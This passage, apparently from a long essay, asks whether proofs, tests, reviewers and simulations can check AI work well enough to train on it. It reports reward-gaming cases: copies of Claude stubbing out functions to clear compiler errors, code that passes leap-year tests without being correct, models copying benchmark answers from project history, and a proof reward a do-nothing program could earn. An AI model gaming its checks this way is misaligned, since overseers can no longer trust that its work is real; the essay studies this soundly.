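The evidence from AlphaProof has the opposite gap. DeepMind has explained how it rewarded the system, but the system scored below the best students at the Olympiad. Later work comes somewhat closer to filling both gaps. Lean FRO records that by January 2026 people working with AI systems had produced Lean proofs for some of the open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. But many of those problems had received little attention, so not all of them were hard, and people did part of the work. A cleaner test would be to train two copies of a model identically,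 except that only one receives rewards from Lean, and then compare them on problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. Neither AlphaProof's Olympiad result nor the Riemann proof provides that comparison.

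## Mathematical proofs written in ordinary language

Mathematicians write most proofs in ordinary language mixed with symbols, and a person checks them by reading. The proofs leave out many steps, which the reader has to fill in or take on trust. Even so, checking a proof is usually much less work than finding it. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years before he first announced a proof in June 1993. By that autumn Nick Katz, one of the referees, had asked a question that exposed a serious gap, and Wiles and Richard Taylor needed until September 1994 to repair the proof.

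Katz was an unusually well-qualified reader. In 2003 Annie and John Selden published a study of eight undergraduates who read four short arguments for a theorem about multiples of 3. The students' first judgements of whether an argument proved the theorem were right 46% of the time, no better than chance. By the end of the interviews, after going over the arguments again, the students were right 81% of the time.

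Experts also disagree about whether a proof is valid. In a study published in 2013, Matthew Inglis and colleagues showed 109 research mathematicians a short argument from undergraduate calculus and found substantial disagreement. Most of those who accepted the argument still did so after hearing an objection that other mathematicians had raised. The mathematicians disagreed partly about how much an author may leave out, so even a human reader's false acceptance rate depends on whose standard one uses.

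Busy readers have also relied on indirect signs, such as whether the author writes like someone who knows the field. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, has pointed out that because of AI, polished writing no longer indicates competence. The New York Times' *As A.I. Makes Strides in Mathematics, Mathematicians Urge Caution* (2026) reports that journal editors were already complaining of plausible AI-generated proofs with errors that mathematicians found hard to spot.

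It is less clear whether people can check a proof they could not have written. Osano (2026) argues in *Ascertaining Learning* that some checks on AI mathematics take a small, limited amount of work, while others require nearly as much competence as doing the mathematics. Osano offers no measurements, but three releases by OpenAI in autumn 2026 gave mathematicians a lot of practice at checking.

### The Navier–Stokes proof and its translation

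The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air flow. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. On 8 September OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that such a flow could break down, and released a written proof and a proof in Lean. About 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours to find the argument, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, and another model took 17 hours to formalise it.

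People found the written version much harder to work with. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that two weeks later mathematicians believed the 166-page proof was correct but had learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said the paper was "not written for humans" and needed serious rewriting. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that mathematicians kept working on it because they knew from the Lean proof that the effort was worthwhile.

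The Lean proof turned out not to be a translation of the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared the two and found that they differ in what they prove along the way and in how they prove it. A much simpler example from their study shows how this can happen. Take the polynomial

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

and the claim that p(x) is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but they wrote a wrong proof of it, which factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and says that both factors are nonnegative. At x = 0 this product is −1, whereas p(0) is 1. The factor x − 1 is also negative whenever x is below 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), a square times a number that cannot be negative when x is at least −1.

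They gave the wrong proof to ChatGPT, running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The model used the correct factorisation instead, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true and the formal proof is valid, but a user who took this as confirmation of the written argument would be wrong.

The mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof are subtler. One step involves an equation Nφ = F, where F is a known smooth function that repeats in two directions and N takes the derivative along a fixed slanted line. To bound the derivatives of φ up to order m, the paper uses derivatives of F up to order m + 4, while the Lean code needs them up to order m + 5.

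The Lean proof needs an extra derivative because it adds up waves differently. Both arguments break F into waves, each with a frequency k, and need the contributions of the fast waves to shrink quickly enough for the sum to be finite. Controlling m + 4 derivatives of F makes the waves shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴. Taking m derivatives of φ uses up m of those powers, and undoing N uses up one more, which leaves 1/|k|³. In two dimensions the sum is finite for any power above 2, so this is enough. The Lean proof uses a less efficient method that leaves 1/|k|⁴, which requires controlling one more derivative.

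Lean has therefore confirmed a weaker estimate than the one in the paper. The count of powers suggests that the paper's estimate is also right, but the Lean proof doesn't establish it. Bastounis and colleagues found a larger difference in a bound on the fluid's pressure, where both the formula and the argument behind it changed.

This casts doubt on the 166-page paper, not on the theorem. The study makes no claim about whether the written proof is correct, and Hindustan Times reports that Anders Hansen, one of the study's authors, thinks the Lean code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. A mathematician who wants to reuse a lemma from the 166-page paper has to check it by reading, as with any other paper.

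Bastounis and colleagues also argue more generally that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem. This argument has the same limits as Wentworth's argument about halting, since someone can still match a particular paper to its Lean code lemma by lemma.

The cubic example matters more for training. A developer who wanted a model to write good proofs in ordinary language might have a second model translate each proof into Lean, and reward the proofs whose translations pass. The wrong argument about p(x) would then receive the full reward. A translator that is better at mathematics can repair more wrong arguments while translating, so this check could accept a larger share of wrong proofs as models improve. The developer would have to check that each translation follows the original, which again requires judging prose.

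### 722 manuscripts at once

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. They came from a test of an unreleased model on about 4,000 problems, and most results took roughly as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), so somebody had to read the manuscripts to check the rest.

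Problems appeared within a day. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. It also revised 14 others to repair proofs, correct claims and clarify assumptions, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), which cites Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn research. Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing Scientific American, credits experts.

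The 17 changed manuscripts, about 2% of the total, are not a reliable measure of the error rate, because some of the changes were minor and very few of the manuscripts can have had a careful reader by then. Andrew Sutherland, who later kept the public record of checks on the Riemann hypothesis proof, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. His view is an informed guess and probably the best estimate available.

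The volume was a problem even for willing readers. The October article in Infobae says Kevin Buzzard went through 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found just going through the list of summaries, about 40 pages long, overwhelming. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him, according to Infobae.

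Bauerschmidt's reaction is how mathematicians normally cope with a flood of submissions, but it works badly here because a reader who throws out everything that looks like slop will lose some correct results. Reading everything is not practical either. If a specialist needed one working week per manuscript, checking all 722 would take one person about 15 years. A typical result took three hours of computation, so checking it would take longer than producing it, the reverse of the usual situation.

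Endorsements from people who have not read a proof do little to show that it is correct. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* described the results as confirmed by OpenAI's new advisory group of mathematicians. But according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, the group said that its involvement did not validate them.

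Alex Townsend of Cornell University suggested in Infobae that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, which would at least have pointed readers to the results most likely to be correct. Sutherland wanted OpenAI to publish the model's failures as well. Outsiders could then see how often the model writes a convincing but wrong proof, and so how much to trust an unchecked manuscript.

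### A committee and 1,147 pages

Yang–Mills theory is the mathematics behind three of the four known fundamental forces. Its predictions match experiments extremely well, but nobody had shown rigorously that the full theory exists as a mathematical object. The Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problem asks for a proof that it does and that it has a mass gap, meaning it predicts no massless particles. On 26 October OpenAI claimed to have proved the first part.

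*Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement, which dates the written proof to 9 September. Because of the proof's length and complexity, OpenAI held it back until the Lean version was finished on 16 October. The Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof had taken 17 hours. OpenAI then gave the 1,147-page proof to five physicists, led by the Nobel laureate David Gross. The committee kept the proof private while it assessed the claim.

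On 10 November the committee of five leading physicists declared itself satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they had checked whether the Lean formalisation, about a million lines of code, corresponded to the problem. They left checking the proof itself to Lean, and said of the written version that "we do not claim to fully understand" it. This was a sensible use of their time, but it means their approval is not evidence that people can check a proof of this length by reading it.

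Even the specification caused a dispute. The official description of the prize problem does not accept a proof of "weak existence" unless it also establishes further properties such as the mass gap. Roughly, such a proof shows that a series of approximations has some limit, but not enough about what that limit is like. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, argues that OpenAI proved only weak existence and so did not solve half of the prize problem.

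The two people who wrote the official description seem more impressed. Arthur Jaffe sits on the committee, and Mint quotes Edward Witten calling the proof a "very important milestone". But a milestone can still fall short of what the prize requires, so this doesn't answer Woit's objection. A Lean check can't resolve it either, because the dispute is about the specification.

OpenAI also claimed to have constructed "a unified completion of the Standard Model", the standard theory of particle physics. The committee later released the 1,147 pages after criticism of the secrecy. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit objects that the theory has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles mass. Physicists, rather than Lean, would also have to judge this objection.

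### Judging one alleged error at a time

Christiano's reply to Wentworth relied on flaws being easier to confirm than to find. Nie, Ye and colleagues at Stanford University measured this difference for mathematical proofs in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026). They built a system called OSVERIFY that filters proofs before they reach an expert.

OSVERIFY uses language models in two roles. The first, the proposer, looks for possible errors. It reads the whole proof, then divides it in two, divides the halves again and examines each piece separately. The second, the validator, receives the problem, the full proof and one alleged error. It decides whether the error is real and, if so, whether it is fatal to the proof or minor. It does this several times for each alleged error to estimate the probability that the error is fatal. If that probability is above a set threshold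 for any alleged error, OSVERIFY rejects the proof.

The study used a measure called AUROC to compare judging an alleged error with judging a whole proof. For whole proofs, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong proof gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. On a set of research-level problems called FirstProof-Eval, the same model scored 0.68 when it judged whole proofs and 0.90 when it judged alleged errors. A validator checking an alleged error has a narrower question to answer and is told where in the proof to look.

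The 0.90 slightly overstates the method's performance, because errors that the proposer misses never reach the validator. The results for the complete system are more useful. Nie and colleagues set the filter to reject at most 5% of correct proofs and compared it with voting, in which a model judges the whole proof many times and the filter counts the votes to reject. The table gives the share of wrong proofs that still reached the expert. Putnam100 is a set of university competition problems, and H2V is another mathematical benchmark.

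| Filter | Putnam100 | H2V | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 62% | 31% | 64% |
| OSVERIFY | 30% | 15% | 42% |
| OSVERIFY with a trained validator | 10% | 17% | 38% |

Averaged over the three sets, OSVERIFY sent experts 46% fewer wrong proofs than voting did, and training the validator raised this to 57%. Most of the benefit came on competition problems. On the research-level problems, which the validator had not seen in training, the reduction grew only from 34% to 41%.

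In the notation of the first section, an expert has to read 1 + (1 − p)f / (pt) proofs for each right one. Suppose one proof in a hundred is right (p = 0.01) and the filter keeps 95% of the right ones (t = 0.95). With the FirstProof-Eval figures for f, the expert reads about 68 proofs for each right one after voting, 45 after OSVERIFY and 40 with the trained validator. The drop from 68 to 40 saves the expert real work, but about 39 of every 40 proofs that the trained validator passes are still wrong.

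The Stanford group deliberately used gpt-oss-120b and gpt-5-mini in these tests, which are far behind the best available models. A stronger model might simply solve the problems, and the test would then show little about checking work beyond the checker's own ability. This choice makes the results more relevant to superhuman answers, though a weak model checking known mathematics is only a rough stand-in for people checking mathematics that nobody knows. The validator's training also depended on known solutions. A model given the reference answer labelled which alleged errors were fatal, and unsolved problems have no reference answer.

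Nie and colleagues also tried OSVERIFY on current research. They report that it found mistakes OpenAI's own models had missed in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints they gave it. Eleven papers are too few to give an error rate for the 722, and a mistake does not necessarily invalidate a proof. Still, the result suggests that many more corrections will follow the 17 made on the first day. In a separate project, OSVERIFY helped an AI system resolve three open conjectures related to the Langlands program, a set of deep links between number theory and other fields. Human experts confirmed those proofs. OSVERIFY can find mistakes but cannot establish that a proof is correct, so someone still has to read the proofs that pass.

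### When reading is enough

In the First Proof challenge of February 2026, people checked AI-written proofs under good conditions. Scientific American reports that 11 leading mathematicians set ten research problems for AI systems to attempt. They had already solved the problems, so they knew what a proof needed and where a false one was likely to go wrong. There were only ten problems, but OpenAI still wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness "is hard to establish without expert review".

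This kind of reading becomes unreliable quite quickly as proofs get longer. Suppose a careful expert misses a fatal error on one page in a thousand, independently of the other pages. A ten-page proof that passes then has a 99% chance of having no such errors. For 166 pages the chance is 85%, and for 1,147 pages it is 32%. The rate is invented and real errors are not independent, but at any fixed rate the chance falls as the proof gets longer.

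Human reading is hard to use as a training signal because training produces so many proofs. With 4,000 problems and 16 attempts at each, one round produces 64,000. If these are competition proofs that each take ten minutes to grade, a hundred graders could mark them in about three weeks, which a large developer can afford. If they are research papers that each take a specialist a week, marking them would take more than 1,300 years of work. A developer can instead have people read a small sample and train a model to imitate their judgements, but then the model is the checker. Whether the checker is a person or a model, training would also reinforce whatever errors it tends to miss.

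OpenAI has not released the model behind the 722 manuscripts, so outsiders can't repeat its results. According to Engadget, Sutherland told Scientific American that outsiders should treat claims about what the model solved from a single prompt as unverified until they can repeat the results. The model's strongest results show that AI systems can produce proofs that experts struggle to read, but not that the systems learned to do this from experts reading proofs.

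## Software checked by tests and by reviewers

A program is easier to check than a written proof in one respect, because a computer can run it. A developer can give it an input and compare the output with the right answer without reading the code. Programmers automate this with tests, small programs that each run a piece of the software and report a failure if the result is wrong. Most teams also have a second programmer read each change before it goes into the product. Both practices are much older than AI coding systems, and there is now a fair amount of evidence about how well they work when AI writes most of the code.

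### How tests become a reward

Suppose a developer wants a function that tells whether a year is a leap year, and writes three tests for it in the language Python:

```
assert is_leap(2024) == True
assert is_leap(2023) == False
assert is_leap(2000) == True
```

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), every function that passes all three tests earns a reward of 1. One attempt might be:

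```
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

This returns True for every year divisible by 4. It passes all three tests but is wrong about 1900 and 2100, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. A worse attempt, `return year in (2000, 2024)`, also passes, because it lists the tested years that are leap years. Both get the same reward as a correct function, so training does not favour the correct one.

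A fourth test, for 1900, catches the first mistake but not the list, which fails only on a leap year it leaves out. Developers can hide the tests from the model, which makes such a list hard to write, and they can test randomly chosen inputs. But random inputs often miss rare mistakes. The divide-by-4 rule is wrong about 3 years in every 400, so a hundred random years would miss the mistake 47% of the time. Somebody also has to supply the right answer for each random test. Most functions have too many possible inputs to test them all. A function that takes two 64-bit whole numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸, and testing them at a billion a second would take about 10²² years.

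The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra pointed out around 1970 that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. A test suite is therefore at best a one-sided check, and a failed test shows that an answer is wrong only if the test itself is correct.

A full specification would cover every input, but writing one can take as much work as writing the program. The complete rule for leap years is one sentence, and the program is little more than that sentence in code. A specification is more useful for sorting a list, because it stays simple however complicated the sorting method is. The output must be in order and contain the same items as the input. Most commercial software is more like the leap-year program. A payroll program has to do something definite when an employee changes tax region in the middle of a month, and a specification that settles every such case contains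 most of the decisions that go into the code.

### Porting Bun in eleven days

Checking takes much less work when the right answers already exist, as they did for Jarred Sumner in May 2026. Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, and wrote it in the language Zig. Many of Bun's crashes came from mishandled memory, such as using a piece of memory after releasing it. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects most mistakes of this kind before the program runs.

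In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes translating 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days while supervising up to 64 copies of Claude at once. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The computation would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so this is a company's account of its own product, although outsiders have confirmed parts of it.

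The compiler was the first check. At one stage it reported about 16,000 errors, and the copies of Claude worked through them. Some copies got rid of errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty stand-ins, which compile but do nothing. Sumner had to change the instructions to stop this, which was the same problem as the list of leap years on a larger scale.

Sumner then relied mainly on Bun's test suite to check the new code. The tests are written in TypeScript and exercise Bun from the outside, so they apply whatever language Bun is written in. On one version of Linux the suite has 60,624 tests containing 1,386,826 assertions, each comparing a result with the expected one. In the first full automated run, 972 test files failed, and two days later 23 still failed. Sumner merged the new code, making it the official version, once every test passed on all six supported platforms. He also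 confirmed that the tests were running. Other copies of Claude reviewed each change without seeing the writer's reasoning, and Sumner compared a lot of the code by eye. But the change added about a million lines, or roughly 92,000 a day for 11 days, far more than one person can read closely.

The test suite missed at least 19 regressions, things that worked before the port and broke afterwards. One came from a line that looks almost the same in Zig and Rust. Zig's `assert` runs the code inside its brackets in every version of the program, but Rust's `debug_assert!` skips that code in the version users get. A step that updated a list of files therefore stopped running except in the developers' debugging version. Another regression came from a placeholder number that lowered a limit on stored file names from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects hit.

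The test suite had missed bugs in the old version too. The team ran it on every change to the Zig code, yet Sumner counts 128 bugs in the last Zig release that the Rust version fixes. The suite could also fail code that worked. One test passed only if Bun gave up on a file with 25,000 levels of nesting. The Rust version uses less memory on such files and was able to read it, so the test failed.

Some of the fixes have worked outside the company. Prisma, which runs Bun on its servers, tested both versions for a known memory leak. The old version's memory use passed 900 MiB after about 96 rounds, while the Rust version's peaked at about 118 MiB over 4,096 rounds. In July Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which suggests the port was already running on a great many computers. The first full release in Rust, *Bun 1.4* (2026),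 followed in August.

This is the best case for a large gap between producing and checking software, but a port is unusually easy to check. Developers can compare the new program with the old one, which a team building something new cannot do. The old program's developers had also already written the tests, so Wei's remark that people can create a gap by preparing the answer key applies almost exactly. Human engineers could have done the port too, though more slowly, and the tests guided a model that Anthropic had already trained. The episode therefore shows that tests can support very fast work, but not that they can train a model to write software no person could.

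### Tests that reject good code

Most tests are far less thorough than Bun's. One example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem gives a model a description of a bug or missing feature and the code from before it was fixed. Hidden tests taken from the project's own fix then check the model's change. A developer could use similar problems for training.

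OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. The tests for 35.5% of the problems required the fix to match some specific detail of how it was written, and those for 18.8% checked for features that the description never mentioned. One set of tests, for example, loads a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails.

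The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI deliberately picked problems that a model often failed. It represents 82 problems, about 16% of the 500. Picking problems this way let the audit find tests that reject correct code, but made it poorly suited to finding tests that accept incorrect code.

Models can also pass an unfair test for the wrong reason. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. If a developer trained a model on such a problem, the model would be rewarded only when it remembered or guessed the name, so training would reinforce remembering and guessing.

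OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. The leading models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports two separate reviews of the tasks. In one, AI agents reviewed the tasks and a researcher made the final decision, judging 27.4% broken. In the other, engineers judged 34.1% broken. An audit by one person, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%.

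If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound tasks would score at most 70%, so at least ten points of the 80.3% must come from broken tasks. Some of those passes may be good guesses about what the tests required, and others may not be solutions at all. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied the answer from the project's stored history.

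The second audit did look for tests so thin that an incomplete fix can pass. The AI agents judged that 4.1% of the tasks had such tests, and the engineers judged that 9.4% did. Both reviews covered only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so other tasks may have the same problem.

In training, tests that check too little do more harm than tests that reject good code, because the model learns to write the bad code they accept. Rejecting good code mostly wastes attempts.

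### What maintainers would accept

A better way to find bad code that passes its tests is to show it to the people who would have to maintain it. In open-source software, maintainers decide which proposed changes, called pull requests, go into a project. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has twice compared maintainers' standards with the tests.

The first comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), used 18 real tasks from two large projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 points. METR then reviewed some of this code by hand and found none that a maintainer could merge without changes. The code often did its main job, but it included too few tests, broke formatting rules or was poorly written.

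For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models, covering 95 problems. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. They weren't told whether a person or a model had written each change. After METR used the 68% figure to adjust for the maintainers' inconsistency, it still found that about half of the AI changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

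The table compares the findings of the three larger studies. "Bad" in the last row means a maintainer would not merge the change.

| Study | Sample | Tests rejecting good code | Tests accepting bad code |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 problems, chosen because a model often failed them | Too narrow in 35.5%, too wide in 18.8% | Not measured |
| OpenAI on SWE-bench Pro | 731 tasks, 286 of them reviewed closely | Part of the 27.4% to 34.1% judged broken | Possible in 4.1% to 9.4% of tasks |
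| METR on SWE-bench Verified | 296 AI changes to 95 problems | 1 of 27 problems checked | About half of the changes that passed |

METR's result implies a high false acceptance rate. Suppose 60 of a model's 100 changes pass the tests and half of those are bad. If all 40 that fail are also bad, as METR's small check suggests is nearly true, then the tests accept 30 of the 70 bad changes, or 43%. Tests with this error rate are useful mainly for checking a model that is usually right.

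Not all of the 30 would be broken programs. Maintainers rejected some changes because the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions, and others because they didn't fix the problem or broke something else. Only the second group contains errors that the tests should have caught. The rejections over style show that tests are a proxy, because maintainers also want code that other people can read and extend.

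METR notes that the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors normally get comments and try again, and that better instructions might fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so current systems may do much better. METR also found that test scores rose faster than maintainers' acceptance, by 9.6 points a year, but the evidence was weak and the difference mostly disappeared when METR kept only the models that had been the best of their time.

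### Reviewers with twice as much to read

Reviewers have to catch whatever the tests miss, and AI has given them far more code to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows one software company from January 2024 to April 2026, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored.

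The company's total output of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The approximate shares below show how the company coped.

| Pull requests that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | 50% | 50% |
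| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The total number of pull requests tripled, so people commented on more of them than before, even though the share they commented on fell. But the share that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, which means the number of unreviewed pull requests grew roughly ninefold.

Despite this, the share of pull requests that the company merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. The merge rate doesn't show that review kept up, since a reviewer who approved everything would have a merge rate of 100%. The rate of undone changes is better evidence because it depends on what happens after the merge, but it misses faults that nobody notices and faults that developers patch without undoing the change. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, while pull requests overall grew 1.8 times. He and colleagues couldn't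 tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones, but they found that in the two weeks after an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

He and colleagues read all this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right, but they don't rule out slower damage. Human review clearly became shallower. The study did not test how good the AI reviewers are, so we can't tell whether the checking as a whole became shallower too.

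The shallower review was not limited to AI-written code. Among pull requests from the same author in the same month, AI-written ones were about as likely as others to get a human review, drew 9% more human comments, and took 20% longer from the first human review to the merge. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8% more rounds of review, but also a finding that many AI-written pull requests got no review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that when people wrote pull requests with AI help, open-source projects closed most of them without any explicit review. Projects approved these pull requests faster and with less scrutiny when they came from contributors with little stake in the code than when they came from core members, while the opposite was true of purely human work.

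A slowdown in the later steps of development would explain why AI tools have increased code much more than finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. With successive generations of AI tools, the number of code changes developers recorded rose by 180%, but projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%. App marketplaces gained a moderate number of new apps, with no increase in total use. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to steps that still need people. They estimate that when AI effort becomes 10% cheaper relative to human effort, producers use only about 2.5% more of it for each unit of human effort, so the two are poor substitutes. Review is an obvious candidate for the slow step, but so are design and deciding what to build, and the study doesn't separate them.

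The software researcher Martin Monperrus argues that people should stop checking what AI produces, because a reviewer who can't keep up ends up approving everything. He thinks AI should both write and review the code. His description of the problem fits He and colleagues' data quite well. His remedy removes the shortage of reviewers, but it helps only if the AI reviewer, however fast it works, catches the AI writer's mistakes.

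### Flaws that surface late

Some faults would get past both the tests and a two-week watch for bug fixes. In March 2012 OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the web relied on, released a version with a missing length check that let strangers read parts of a server's memory. Another developer had reviewed the code. Researchers disclosed the flaw, known as Heartbleed, in April 2014, and the repair took a few lines. Ordinary use had not exposed it because users don't normally send deliberately malformed requests.

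Security testers try to find such flaws sooner by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Bun's team began fuzzing all its parsers, the parts that read files and code, after merging the Rust version. According to Sumner, 100 billion runs had led to about 15 fixes by July. The team also completed 11 rounds of AI security review after the merge. Neither fuzzing nor review can show that no security flaws remain, and both took place after the port had passed its tests.

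Maintainability is even harder to measure because it depends on how much work later changes will take. He and colleagues survey mixed evidence. Several studies link AI-written code to shortcuts that need cleaning up later, or find that developers rewrite it more often. But in a controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues, developers who took over code written with AI help had no more trouble extending it than those who took over code written without it.

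Developers can't easily train a model to write secure or clear code, because rewards have to arrive during the training run and a security hole may take two years to appear. They can reward results that are available immediately, such as a clean report from a security scanner or a low complexity score, but these are proxies, and a model can learn to satisfy them without writing more secure or clearer code.

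### Proving a program correct

Formal verification proves that a property holds for all inputs instead of testing a sample of them. Rust's compiler already does this for a narrow property. Code that it accepts cannot misuse memory in certain ways, whatever the input. Programmers get this guarantee without writing a specification, because the rules are the same for every program. They can switch some of the rules off by marking a block of code "unsafe", which makes them partly responsible for memory safety in that block. About 4% of Bun's Rust code is inside such blocks, often because it calls libraries in other languages.

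Proving that a program does everything it should takes much more work. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced such a proof for seL4, the small core of an operating system. The program had about 8,700 lines of C code, and its specification had about 4,900 lines. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took around 20 person-years, compared with about two for designing and writing the program.

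Testing can work very well. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues reported that they had found more than 325 previously unknown bugs in C compilers by running the compilers on randomly generated programs. One of the compilers was CompCert, whose central parts have been formally proved to preserve the meaning of the program they translate. In about six years of processor time, the researchers found no case in which those parts produced wrong code, though they did find bugs in parts that the proof didn't cover.

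AI systems could make proofs take far less work, as de Moura's example of the data-compression library suggests. The weak point is then the specification. The theorem in that example, that decompression returns the original data, also holds for a program that leaves every file unchanged. A model rewarded only for proving the theorem could therefore earn its reward with a program that compresses nothing. The developer can't fix this by requiring every file to shrink, since no lossless method can shorten all files. Someone still has to decide which files matter and test how well the program compresses a sample of them.

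## Designs scored by calculation, simulation and experiment

A compression program can be correct and still compress badly. Most designs, from computer chips to drugs, can likewise be better or worse as well as right or wrong, so checking them usually gives a score, which can rank even the failed attempts. How far to trust a score depends on where it comes from. A computer can calculate some scores exactly in a fraction of a second. Others need a simulation, which may leave something out, or an experiment, which can take weeks or years.

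### How AlphaEvolve searches

DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses language models to improve computer programs. The user supplies a first program, which may be crude, and an evaluator, a piece of code that runs any candidate program and returns one or more scores. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the cycle that follows:

1. AlphaEvolve picks a program from its database, along with some other earlier programs as inspiration.
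2. It puts them into a prompt together with their scores, and asks a Gemini model for an improvement.
3. The model replies with an edit to the code.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program and scores it. Quick tests come first, so that only promising programs go on to the slow ones.
5. AlphaEvolve stores the program and its scores in the database, and the cycle starts again.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this to natural selection. Thousands of proposals are usually enough, so a developer can use as much as 100 hours of computing to score one of them.

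The cycle does not change the Gemini model. The scores determine which programs AlphaEvolve keeps, so AlphaEvolve is evidence that a check can guide a search, but only indirect evidence about training. However, the same scores could serve as rewards, and Novikov and colleagues cite a group that combined this kind of search with reinforcement learning.

### Forty-eight multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrices, which are grids of numbers. To get one entry of the product of two matrices, you take a row of the first and a column of the second, multiply them pair by pair and add up the results. For 2 × 2 matrices this takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to do it with seven. Two of his seven products are

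p₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)

p₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂

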